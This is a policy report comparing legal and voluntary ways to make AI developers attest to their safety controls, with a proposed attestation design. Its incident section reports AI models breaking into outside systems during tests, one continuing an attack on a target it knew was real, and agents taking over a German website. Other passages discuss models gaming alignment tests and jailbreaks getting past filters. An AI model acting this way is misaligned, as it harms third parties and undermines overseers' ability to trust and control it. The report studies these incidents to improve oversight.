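The AI Act allows much larger fines than the American state laws do. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A fine of that size gives a board reason to take an interest in what the company tells the AI Office, even if no director signs it.

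### Who signs under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for several signatures, all from people outside the AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it in July 2026.

The bill uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and adds duties for developers with higher revenue and AI spending. A *large* developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a *very large* developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

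A large developer would have to publish and follow a framework, then pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted documents. The audit report would cover:

- whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework;
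- any material deviations, and the reasons for them;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it had put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough power;
- the methods and information the auditor used.

The lead auditor would sign to certify the results. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor would thus assess whether a senior person was in charge, but that person would not have to sign anything. No other provision requires an officer of the developer to provide a certificate. A large developer would file a yearly registration naming three contacts, but the main contact would be responsible only for "receiving inquiries".

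Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed *independent verification organisation* (IVO). The annual audit checks whether a developer followed its framework, but a developer can fully follow a weak one. The IVO would judge whether the framework and controls were good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is much harder to assess than whether staff followed a procedure.

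The IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its lead partner would certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations.

The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO in writing how it was responding to any recommendations. The IVO would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would send the Under Secretary its own report, including the IVO's main findings and opinion. A material misrepresentation or omission in the developer's report could cost up to $1 million, and each day the violation continued would count separately.

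This post-assessment report is the closest the bill comes to an attestation by the developer, lacking only a requirement that someone at the developer read and sign it. The report is specific, it goes to an official who can act on it, and a false statement in it carries a large penalty. If the IVO later found that part of the report was no longer accurate, the IVO would have to notify the Under Secretary within seven days. MORSECORP left its wrong score in place for eleven months after a consultant gave it the correct one, and a rule like this would have required the consultant to report the error.

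### What a false statement would cost under the bill

The FRONTIER Act's general ban on false statements is narrower than the one in California's SB 53. It covers only the reports that developers publish with new or substantially changed models, and only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. A sincere claim made without reasonable grounds could therefore violate SB 53 but not the federal bill. The bill also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but this adds little because a developer can hardly make a knowingly false statement in good faith.

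However, the penalty is heavier. At $1 million a day, a false statement that stayed on a developer's website for 100 days could cost the developer $100 million.

Auditors would face less legal risk. The bill sets civil penalties for developers that report falsely, but none for a lead auditor who signs a false report. An IVO may not knowingly make a material misrepresentation, but the main sanction is the loss of its licence. The IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, unless someone proved by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Other federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to the government, and could apply to a partner who signed a false report to the Under Secretary.

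Some immunity is probably necessary, because few firms would assess a frontier model for a fee if one missed flaw could make them liable for billions of dollars of damage. But auditors approved most of the wrong control reports in Rice and Weber's sample, so an outside auditor's signature may not be reliable. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a repeat assessment to validate an IVO's findings, which may do more than the certification to keep IVOs careful.

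Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would be temporary, and the developer could seek an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Anyone who wilfully violated the order could face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill itself would impose no personal penalty on an executive who had misled the government about the model's safeguards before the emergency.

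The bill also gives employees no protected way to report a violation, an objection that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raised in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The government would depend on auditors to discover violations that the developer's own staff might already know about.

### Whether states could ask for more

The July bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

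The bill would probably also bar states from requiring a developer's executive to sign an attestation, and it does not require one itself. It defines risk transparency to include any disclosure to a state about the practices a developer uses to manage catastrophic risk, which would cover a signed statement to NYDFS about a safety programme.

Trahan has since moved away from this position. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public at the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

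The bill is very unlikely to become law in its July form. The current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse, and Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author. If her version passed, a state could require an executive's certificate in addition to the federal audits.

Other federal proposals focus on the technology. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems, and another under which NIST would develop ways to discover and control AI agents. Rules like these could give an executive something concrete to attest to, since an inspector can test whether a shutdown procedure works.

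### What Anthropic has proposed

In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed legislation that would have required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and certify that they were complying with them. It would also have made lying about compliance illegal. This would have closed the gap in SB 53 that lets a developer stay silent, but the company would have made the certification rather than a named officer.

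Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress in 2026, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts. The draft builds on a framework Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

Under the draft, developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue the order.

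Baker Botts's summary of the draft doesn't mention an executive's signature, but the summary is short and the draft is private. Anthropic is proposing rules that would bind itself, so it has an interest in keeping them tolerable. It may have an equal interest in making sure competitors can't skip work it already does. The draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation and risk disclosure, so it could create the same obstacle to a state attestation requirement as the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

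### The White House Accord

AI executives have publicly signed one document about their companies' safety controls, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and six technology executives signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* (Yeni Şafak) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Brockman co-founded OpenAI but is not its chief executive.

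The accord commits each company to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
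3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

Banks have long used a similar structure, in which different people run a control, oversee it and audit it. The auditors check whether the control operates in practice, which is more demanding than checking whether a policy exists.

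The executives signed a promise, not an attestation. "We will implement robust controls" is a promise that can be broken, but it makes no checkable claim about the controls on the day of signing. The auditors report to the company's own directors. The four commitments do not give the government or the public access to the findings, so an outsider would not know how many problems, if any, the auditors had found.

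The accord also gives each company much freedom to choose its checker. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common auditor and specifies no testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. One company could hire a team to attack its models for three months, another could pay for a week of interviews, and both could honour the third layer.

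Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that AI will work as intended. His claim would be easier to accept if the companies had agreed to publish, for example, the auditor's name and a summary of its findings. The accord itself has no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so a company that never hired an auditor might face some legal risk, but a case about a vague word such as "robust" would be hard to win.

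According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A legislator could do so by changing the verbs to the past tense, adding dates and requiring the same six people to sign again every year. The rules would also have to say who signs if an executive leaves. Lau and colleagues report that Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November and returned 11 days later. A certificate due while he was away would have had no obvious signer.

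### Approvals under the companies' own policies

Some developers' policies already give named executives a role in safety decisions. As they stood in 2025, the policies of three leading developers differed in how clearly they identified the person responsible:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether the safeguards for a model were sufficient.
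- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had an internal Safety Advisory Group make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive had chosen, made the decision, and a committee of the board oversaw the process.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval to the appropriate corporate governance body and did not name an officer.

Unlike an attestation, which is a claim about facts, an approval is a decision. An executive can approve a model while knowing that one safeguard is weak, perhaps because the risk seems small or a competitor is about to release something similar, so an approval provides less information about the controls than an attestation would. It does establish who decided and when, and it usually rests on a written report that an investigator could read afterwards. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca of TSB on a similar kind of record, without a regulatory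 certificate.

A company can rewrite its own policy, and an executive who ignores it may answer only to colleagues. California's SB 53 partly changes this. If a large developer's published framework requires approval before a model is released, the developer must comply, and releasing the model without approval could lead to a penalty. Falsely claiming that approval was given could also violate the law's ban on misleading statements. The law therefore makes some voluntary sign-off requirements enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to leave them out of their frameworks.

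### What Sarbanes-Oxley certificates cover

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are listed on US stock exchanges, so their chief executives and chief financial officers already sign Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. These certificates cover AI risk only to the extent that it affects what the company tells investors.

Suppose an annual report says the company tests its models for dangerous abilities before release. If the chief executive knows that staff skipped the tests for the latest model, and that fact would matter to investors, the section 302 certificate could be false. The officers also vouch for the company's disclosure controls, which may need to ensure that a safety team's discovery of a failed safeguard reaches them.

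The certificate's main weakness is its materiality test, which depends on what would matter to a reasonable investor. A risk that would fall mainly on other people may hardly affect the value of a very large company until it materialises, and a $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be too small to notice in Alphabet's accounts. Section 404 is even less useful here, because a company could truthfully report that its controls over financial reporting were effective while its model-testing programme was chaotic.

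A developer that sells shares to the public for the first time takes on these duties and one more. Its chief executive, its senior finance officers and most of its directors must sign the registration statement, the document that describes the company to investors. If the statement contains a material falsehood, investors can sue the people who signed it. An officer can escape liability by showing that he or she investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. This defence rewards inquiry, unlike the certificates that brokerages sign for NSCC. The share offering may be the first time the developer's executives are personally liable for what it tells the public about the dangers of its models.

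A company must include the section 302 and 906 certificates from its first periodic reports onward, but it need not include management's assessment of financial controls until its second annual report.

### The instruments compared

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Instrument and status | Who signs | What they state | Who receives it | Who checks | What a falsehood costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
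| SB 53, in force | No named officer; the company publishes | Its safety framework, and a report on each new model | The public; some reports go to the state | No compulsory audit; the Attorney General can investigate | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The company publishes and reports | Its safety framework, and any incidents | The public and an office in NYDFS | The state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
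| EU code of practice, voluntary, backed by the AI Act | The company signs the code once | A framework, and why each model's risks are acceptable | The AI Office | The AI Office, and usually independent evaluators | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Compliance, remaining risks and how the signer verified them | California's Attorney General | An independent auditor | Perjury in early versions, civil penalties in the last |
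| FRONTIER Act, July text, not passed | Lead auditor; lead partner of the IVO | Compliance with the framework; adequacy of the controls | The developer, the Under Secretary and, with redactions, the public | The auditor and the IVO; the Under Secretary can order a repeat | Up to $1 million a day for the developer; loss of licence for the IVO |
| White House Accord, voluntary | Six technology executives | A promise of four layers of control | The public sees the promise; the board sees the audit findings | An external auditor that the company chooses | No penalty in the accord |
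| Company approval rules, 2025 versions | Chief executive or another internal decision-maker, depending on the company | That a model may go ahead | The company | Internal safety staff and, at some companies, the board | Internal consequences; possibly a penalty under SB 53 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, in force for listed companies | Chief executive and finance chief | That the report does not mislead investors, and that they have evaluated disclosure controls | The SEC and investors | The SEC; an auditor for the accounts | Civil liability; prison for knowingly false section 906 certificates |

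## What could an AI executive truthfully attest about safety?

An AI executive could truthfully attest to many facts about a company's safety work, such as which tests it ran and the results. But no executive has the evidence to attest that a frontier model is safe, because that is a prediction about what the model and millions of users will do. Regulators and customers would like something close to that prediction. Some of the statements they could get instead are easier to support with evidence than others.

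### From a policy to a prediction

| Statement | AI example | What an assessor could check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | "We have published a framework for managing catastrophic risk." | The document, its date and who approved it | Staff may ignore it |
| The company ran a named test before release | "From 3 to 14 March we ran our biological weapons test on the released version of the model." | Logs, settings, the version tested and who saw the result | The result may have been bad, or the test may miss the danger |
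| A safeguard worked in a stated share of tests | "Our filter blocked 1,980 of 2,000 requests for help with a nerve agent." | A repeat of some of the tests, plus new requests that the company has not seen | Real attackers may try something else |
| The model will not cause a catastrophe | "Nobody will be able to use this model to kill thousands of people." | Only the reasoning and the evidence behind it | Almost anything |

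The first three statements correspond roughly to attesting that a control is designed, implemented and effective. The fourth has no equivalent in the financial certificates, which require a finance chief to vouch for last year's accounts but not for the company's future solvency.

Anyone can easily confirm that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists. However, its process for assessing and reducing risk applies to models that OpenAI has released and only in some cases to models it uses internally. An executive who vouched for the framework would therefore give readers little information about a model still in training.

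A statement about a named test is more useful, provided the company tested the same version it released. The signer should also report the result. Otherwise the reader is like NSCC, which learns that a brokerage had a review but not what the reviewer found. Even a good result may be misleading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. Before it built them, a true statement that the company had run all its tests would not have disclosed these failures.

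A success rate is more informative still, but attackers can try more than once. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. Someone who rewords a request 100 times, with an independent 1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 - 0.99¹⁰⁰). The signer therefore needs to state whether 99% is the share of single requests blocked or the share of persistent attackers stopped.

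There is also no agreed pass mark. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that none of twelve companies had published a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). An executive can therefore report that safeguards blocked 99% of jailbreak attempts without readers knowing whether the company considers that enough.

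No amount of testing can prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe. Adding "to the best of my knowledge" would only turn the prediction into a statement about the executive's beliefs, which an optimist could sign sincerely. Attesting instead that "the risk is acceptable" doesn't help much without a definition of acceptable. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept.

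Outsiders can still give an informed opinion. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A regulator should want to hear that opinion, but it is still a judgement, and an executive adds nothing by repeating it under oath.

### What accountants and security assessors have

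Accountants share criteria for judging whether financial controls work, and security assessors can use published lists such as Swift's, but AI developers mostly write their own criteria. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive and president have proposed common standards. These would require companies to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set level of ability. The levels would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other tests.

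OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and that the measure does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' values, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, so an executive could sign an accurate score that no assessor could reproduce.

AI safety also lacks a definition of material weakness, so managers have no agreed point at which they must report that their controls are ineffective. New York's cybersecurity regulation leaves "material" undefined too, but a bank and its regulator at least agree that a thief should not be able to send payments. With AI, the seriousness of a failing depends heavily on the subject. A filter that misses one request in a hundred may be good enough for insults but far too weak for instructions on making a nerve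 agent.

An AI system also keeps changing after it is assessed, whereas a company's accounts for 2025 stay the same unless the company restates them. A developer can retrain the model, give it new tools or let it work for days instead of minutes, and the old test results may no longer apply.

The latest AI models might recognise a test of their *alignment* (whether they do what people intend), aim for a good score, and then behave quite differently in real use. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left the company, described this possibility, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Security assessors have less of this problem, because a server that accepts a password alone will do so whether or not it is being assessed.

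Finally, accountants can learn from restated accounts, and security assessors from breaches. AI developers have few known incidents to learn from, and some of the harms they worry about could be irreversible. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers therefore may not be able to learn gradually from accidents the way older industries did.

### Twelve companies' frameworks

Stelling and her colleagues carried out the study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each company's framework on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% on one it covered moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% on one where it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The researchers grouped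 the criteria into four equally weighted areas (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process) and weighted them by importance within each area. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between such a company and the median was widest in governance, where it would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because governance practices already exist in banking and other industries, and most AI companies haven't adopted them.

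Two of the governance results bear directly on who could sign an attestation and on what evidence:

- *Executive risk officers*. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy did not make clear whether this officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them. At most of the companies, an outsider could not name an obvious signer below the chief executive.
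- *Internal audit*. Seven companies scored 0%, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Microsoft had the highest score, 50%. A signer without internal auditors has to rely on the people who run the controls or pay an outside firm.

Outside audits were more common but often narrow. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the twelve committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

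The study scored documents, so a company with good controls and a short framework would score badly. A company can also get credit for commitments it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual report on it, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. And the scores for Anthropic describe its policy of May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026. These problems do little to weaken the findings on risk officers and auditors, since a company that had them would have little reason to leave them out of its framework.

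### Why a vague promise is easy to sign

Several companies promised to develop *mitigations* (measures that reduce a risk) without specifying them. Anthropic's policy referred to developing plans to audit its security programme, and Google DeepMind's referred to "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". Stelling and colleagues accept that this flexibility may be practical, because nobody knows exactly which mitigations will work against abilities that models do not have yet.

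It also makes the promise very easy to attest. An executive can truthfully sign "we are developing plans to audit our security" after one meeting and a rough draft, and can sign it again a year later even if the draft has not changed. No test could prove the statement false. But "an outside firm audited every server that held our most capable model in June" is false if the firm missed one, so the signer has a reason to ask for a list of those servers.

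The word "may" has the same effect. In August 2025 xAI published a new version of its framework that replaced "would" with "may" in several places. A company that says it "may" give outside testers access hasn't broken its commitment if it never does. California's SB 53, which makes published rules binding, probably encourages this kind of drafting.

Other commitments depend on competitors. One of Meta's thresholds applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. An executive who attested that Meta had stayed below this threshold would be attesting partly to what other companies' models could do. The statement could therefore become easier to sign whenever a competitor released a dangerous model.

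A developer can keep its flexibility and still make a checkable statement by separating the safeguards it has from the ones it plans. The signer would attest only to the existing safeguards.

### What a signer could have said on 30 June

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, with the earliest incidents in April. The tests required the models to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

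In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) states that neither company had known about the open connection. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

OpenAI also learned of an intrusion late. In June, one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) gained access to an Australian government portal, but the company did not find out until August.

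Suppose that both companies had required a senior executive to sign a statement on 30 June. Four possible versions would have had quite different results:

| Statement | Would it have been true? | Would preparing it have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| "We have a policy of isolating models during security tests." | Yes, if the company had one | No |
| "No model has entered an outside system without permission this year." | No, at either company | Only if somebody had searched the records |
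| "To the best of my knowledge, no model has entered an outside system without permission this year." | Yes, if the signer knew of no other incident | No |
| "In June our staff tried to reach the internet from every machine used in isolated tests, and every attempt failed." | No, at Anthropic | Yes, at Anthropic, if they had really tried |

The knowledge qualifier would have protected the executive who signed but misled readers. An Anthropic executive could have signed the third statement in good faith in June, even though at least one outside organisation had already suffered an intrusion.

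A duty of reasonable inquiry would have made this harder. The executive would have needed grounds for believing that the test machines were isolated, and the supplier's own belief is weak grounds. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca of TSB partly because he had not ensured that the bank obtained enough assurance from its supplier. An AI executive who never had anyone test a supplier's network would be in a similar position.

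Anthropic named several measures that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet before the tests began, monitoring the logs during the tests and reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly. The first would probably have taken the least effort, since an engineer who tried to open an outside website from one of the affected machines could have found the open connection in minutes. The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic later reviewed, so an assessor who read a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them.

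Searching the records was also effective. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Knowing what to look for must have helped, but a signer who asked in June whether any model had reached the internet might still have had an answer within a week.

A connection test would be less useful for an agent that is supposed to have some internet access. Someone would instead have to compare the sites the agent contacted with the sites it had permission to use. That comparison might have exposed the access to the Australian portal in June, if OpenAI had kept complete records. OpenAI has since recommended storing transcripts of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

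Even a careful statement can go out of date. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. In July, it was therefore safer to say "we have found three incidents" than "there were three incidents".

The same report revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. An executive who signed a statement about incidents in that period could have relied on a knowledge qualifier only if none of these officials had told him or her about the takeover. A company could exploit this by keeping the signer uninformed, so it matters as much whose knowledge the statement covers as whether it has a qualifier.

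An executive should be especially careful about attesting to causes. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show that its models had bad goals. A critic whose list of complaints thezvi reproduced says Anthropic later walked the letter back. An engineer can confirm that a connection was open, but it is harder to establish what the incidents reveal about the models, particularly as one of the three recognised that its target was real and continued the attack.

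### Safety cases

If an executive can't attest that a model is safe, the company can at least set out why it believes so and let others look for mistakes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as a way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

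Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that these cases typically use for AI:

- *Inability*: the model cannot do the dangerous thing. The evidence is that it failed at the task even when skilled testers tried to make it succeed.
- *Control*: the model might be able to do it, but safeguards would stop it. The evidence is that the safeguards held when testers attacked them.
- *Alignment*: the model is unlikely to attempt it. This is the hardest to support, because a model that recognises a test could pass it and act differently later.

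For example, a developer might want to show that a model in training will not break into outside systems. The developer could argue that the training machines have no route to the internet, that a monitor would detect an attempt to find one, and that an alarm would stop the run before the model did any damage. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as failed connection attempts, the share of staged escapes that the monitor caught, and the time the run took to stop in a drill. A critic can then challenge a specific claim instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe".

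But a safety case is only as reliable as its evidence. If Anthropic had written one for its security tests and supported the first claim with Irregular's assurance, the argument would have looked sound even though the connection was still open.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.) Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert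 in time, the run would pause automatically.

The veto is the best part of the proposal, because a single doubtful reviewer could stop a run without persuading the others. Performance reviews give managers a reason to take safety seriously, but also a reason to describe an incident as minor.

The most basic objection is that the evidence may be too weak for the argument to count as a safety case. OpenAI concedes much of this, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability adds complexity. An executive who attested that a "safety case" existed might therefore give readers more confidence than the document justified.

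The September guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use of the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, went further and reported that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to public release. A board committee can oversee these decisions, but the people who write and approve the safety case still work for the company that wants to release the model.

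Robinson wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it moved from one launch to the next, and that AI companies needed the layers of redundancy found in nuclear power plants. A safety case can show that a company is relying on a single safeguard, but the company still has to delay the launch and build a second one.

These objections are good reasons not to have an executive sign a safety case's conclusion. The executive could more reasonably attest that the evidence is accurate and that the case includes the results that count against its conclusion and records the reviewers' objections. The CFTC similarly requires a clearing house's compliance officer to certify that a report is accurate and complete, even if it describes serious failings.

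Outside assessors could then test the argument. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about whether its models might secretly work against their developers:

1. Training did not encourage such subversion.
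2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim has the same weakness as the June statement that no model had entered an outside system. Apollo can establish only that it found no attempts in the records it searched. Apollo can test the fourth claim by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors catch, although real subversion might be better hidden.

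Apollo's agreement also provides for attestation by OpenAI. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation". OpenAI can refuse, but thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that it may then disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. A reader would learn something either way, provided Apollo can describe in enough detail what OpenAI declined to confirm.

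## How could an attestation for frontier AI developers be designed?

A useful attestation would list the safety commitments a developer had kept, the ones it had broken and the ones nobody had tested. The chief executive and the head of safety would sign it every year, and a shorter version before each major release. No AI developer appears to have signed anything like this. Some parts of the design come from published proposals. The overall design, the model statement and the worked example are new and draw on how the financial schemes have fared.

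### Who should sign?

A chief executive can delay a release or pay for more tests, which is why Sarbanes-Oxley and the market access rule rely on chief executives. But Knight Capital's chief executive sincerely vouched for controls that did not work. A head of safety is more likely to know that a test crashed halfway through, but may not be able to stop the launch.

The published proposals for AI single out one officer at each developer. An early version of SB 1047, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have required one senior officer's signature. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have each developer name one corporate officer as primarily responsible for its safety framework, though the developer itself would make the certification.

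New York's two-signature rule for cybersecurity is a better template, because one signatory knows the programme and the other controls its budget. Its main danger is that the head of safety becomes a scapegoat. For example, the head of safety might ask for ten more testers in March, get two, and sign under pressure in December. If an AI model then causes harm, the company can use the signature to claim that its own expert approved everything. Good candidates might refuse the job because of this risk.

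The two signers should therefore attest to different things. Both would attest to the test results, but only the chief executive would attest that the head of safety had received the staff, money and authority they asked for, and would list every request the company refused. That signed list would include the request for the eight missing testers. The company should also have to tell the regulator promptly if the head of safety refuses to sign or leaves the job.

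### Who should receive it?

A statement that goes only to the board, like the audit findings under the White House Accord, is of little use to anyone outside the company. Anthropic's proposal would have developers certify their compliance on a public website. But a candid public statement could help attackers. For example, if a developer discloses that its filter for questions about biological weapons often fails in Portuguese, people trying to get past the filter will know which language to use.

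Filing two versions of the attestation would solve most of this problem. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses how outsiders could check whether AI companies follow their own frameworks. One option it describes is to publish the overall result and give a summary report privately to key recipients. For an attestation, the regulator would get everything, and the public would get the number of failures and the general area and repair date of each. The company would publish the details of a failure once it had fixed it. Swift similarly lets its users decide which counterparties see the details of their attestations.

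Attackers would have reason to steal a regulator's records of unrepaired weaknesses. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let only officials with a specific need to know read developers' confidential risk reports. But companies may also use secrecy to hide embarrassing information. The bill would require a developer that redacts a publication to justify the redaction and send the full text to the Under Secretary of Commerce. An attestation rule could go further and forbid companies to redact the number of commitments they had broken or not tested.

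### When, and for which models?

A yearly statement, like New York's, makes the signers review the whole programme, but a developer may release several models in a year. Anthropic's proposal would also require a company to confirm, before deploying a frontier model, that it had implemented its framework. SB 1047 would have required a statement within 30 days of using or releasing a model. Signing before release is better because the company can still fix a problem before it reaches users and has a strong reason to do so quickly.

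According to Google DeepMind's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), external releases and large-scale internal deployments take place only after the appropriate governance function has found the safety case adequate. A named person could sign an attestation at that point.

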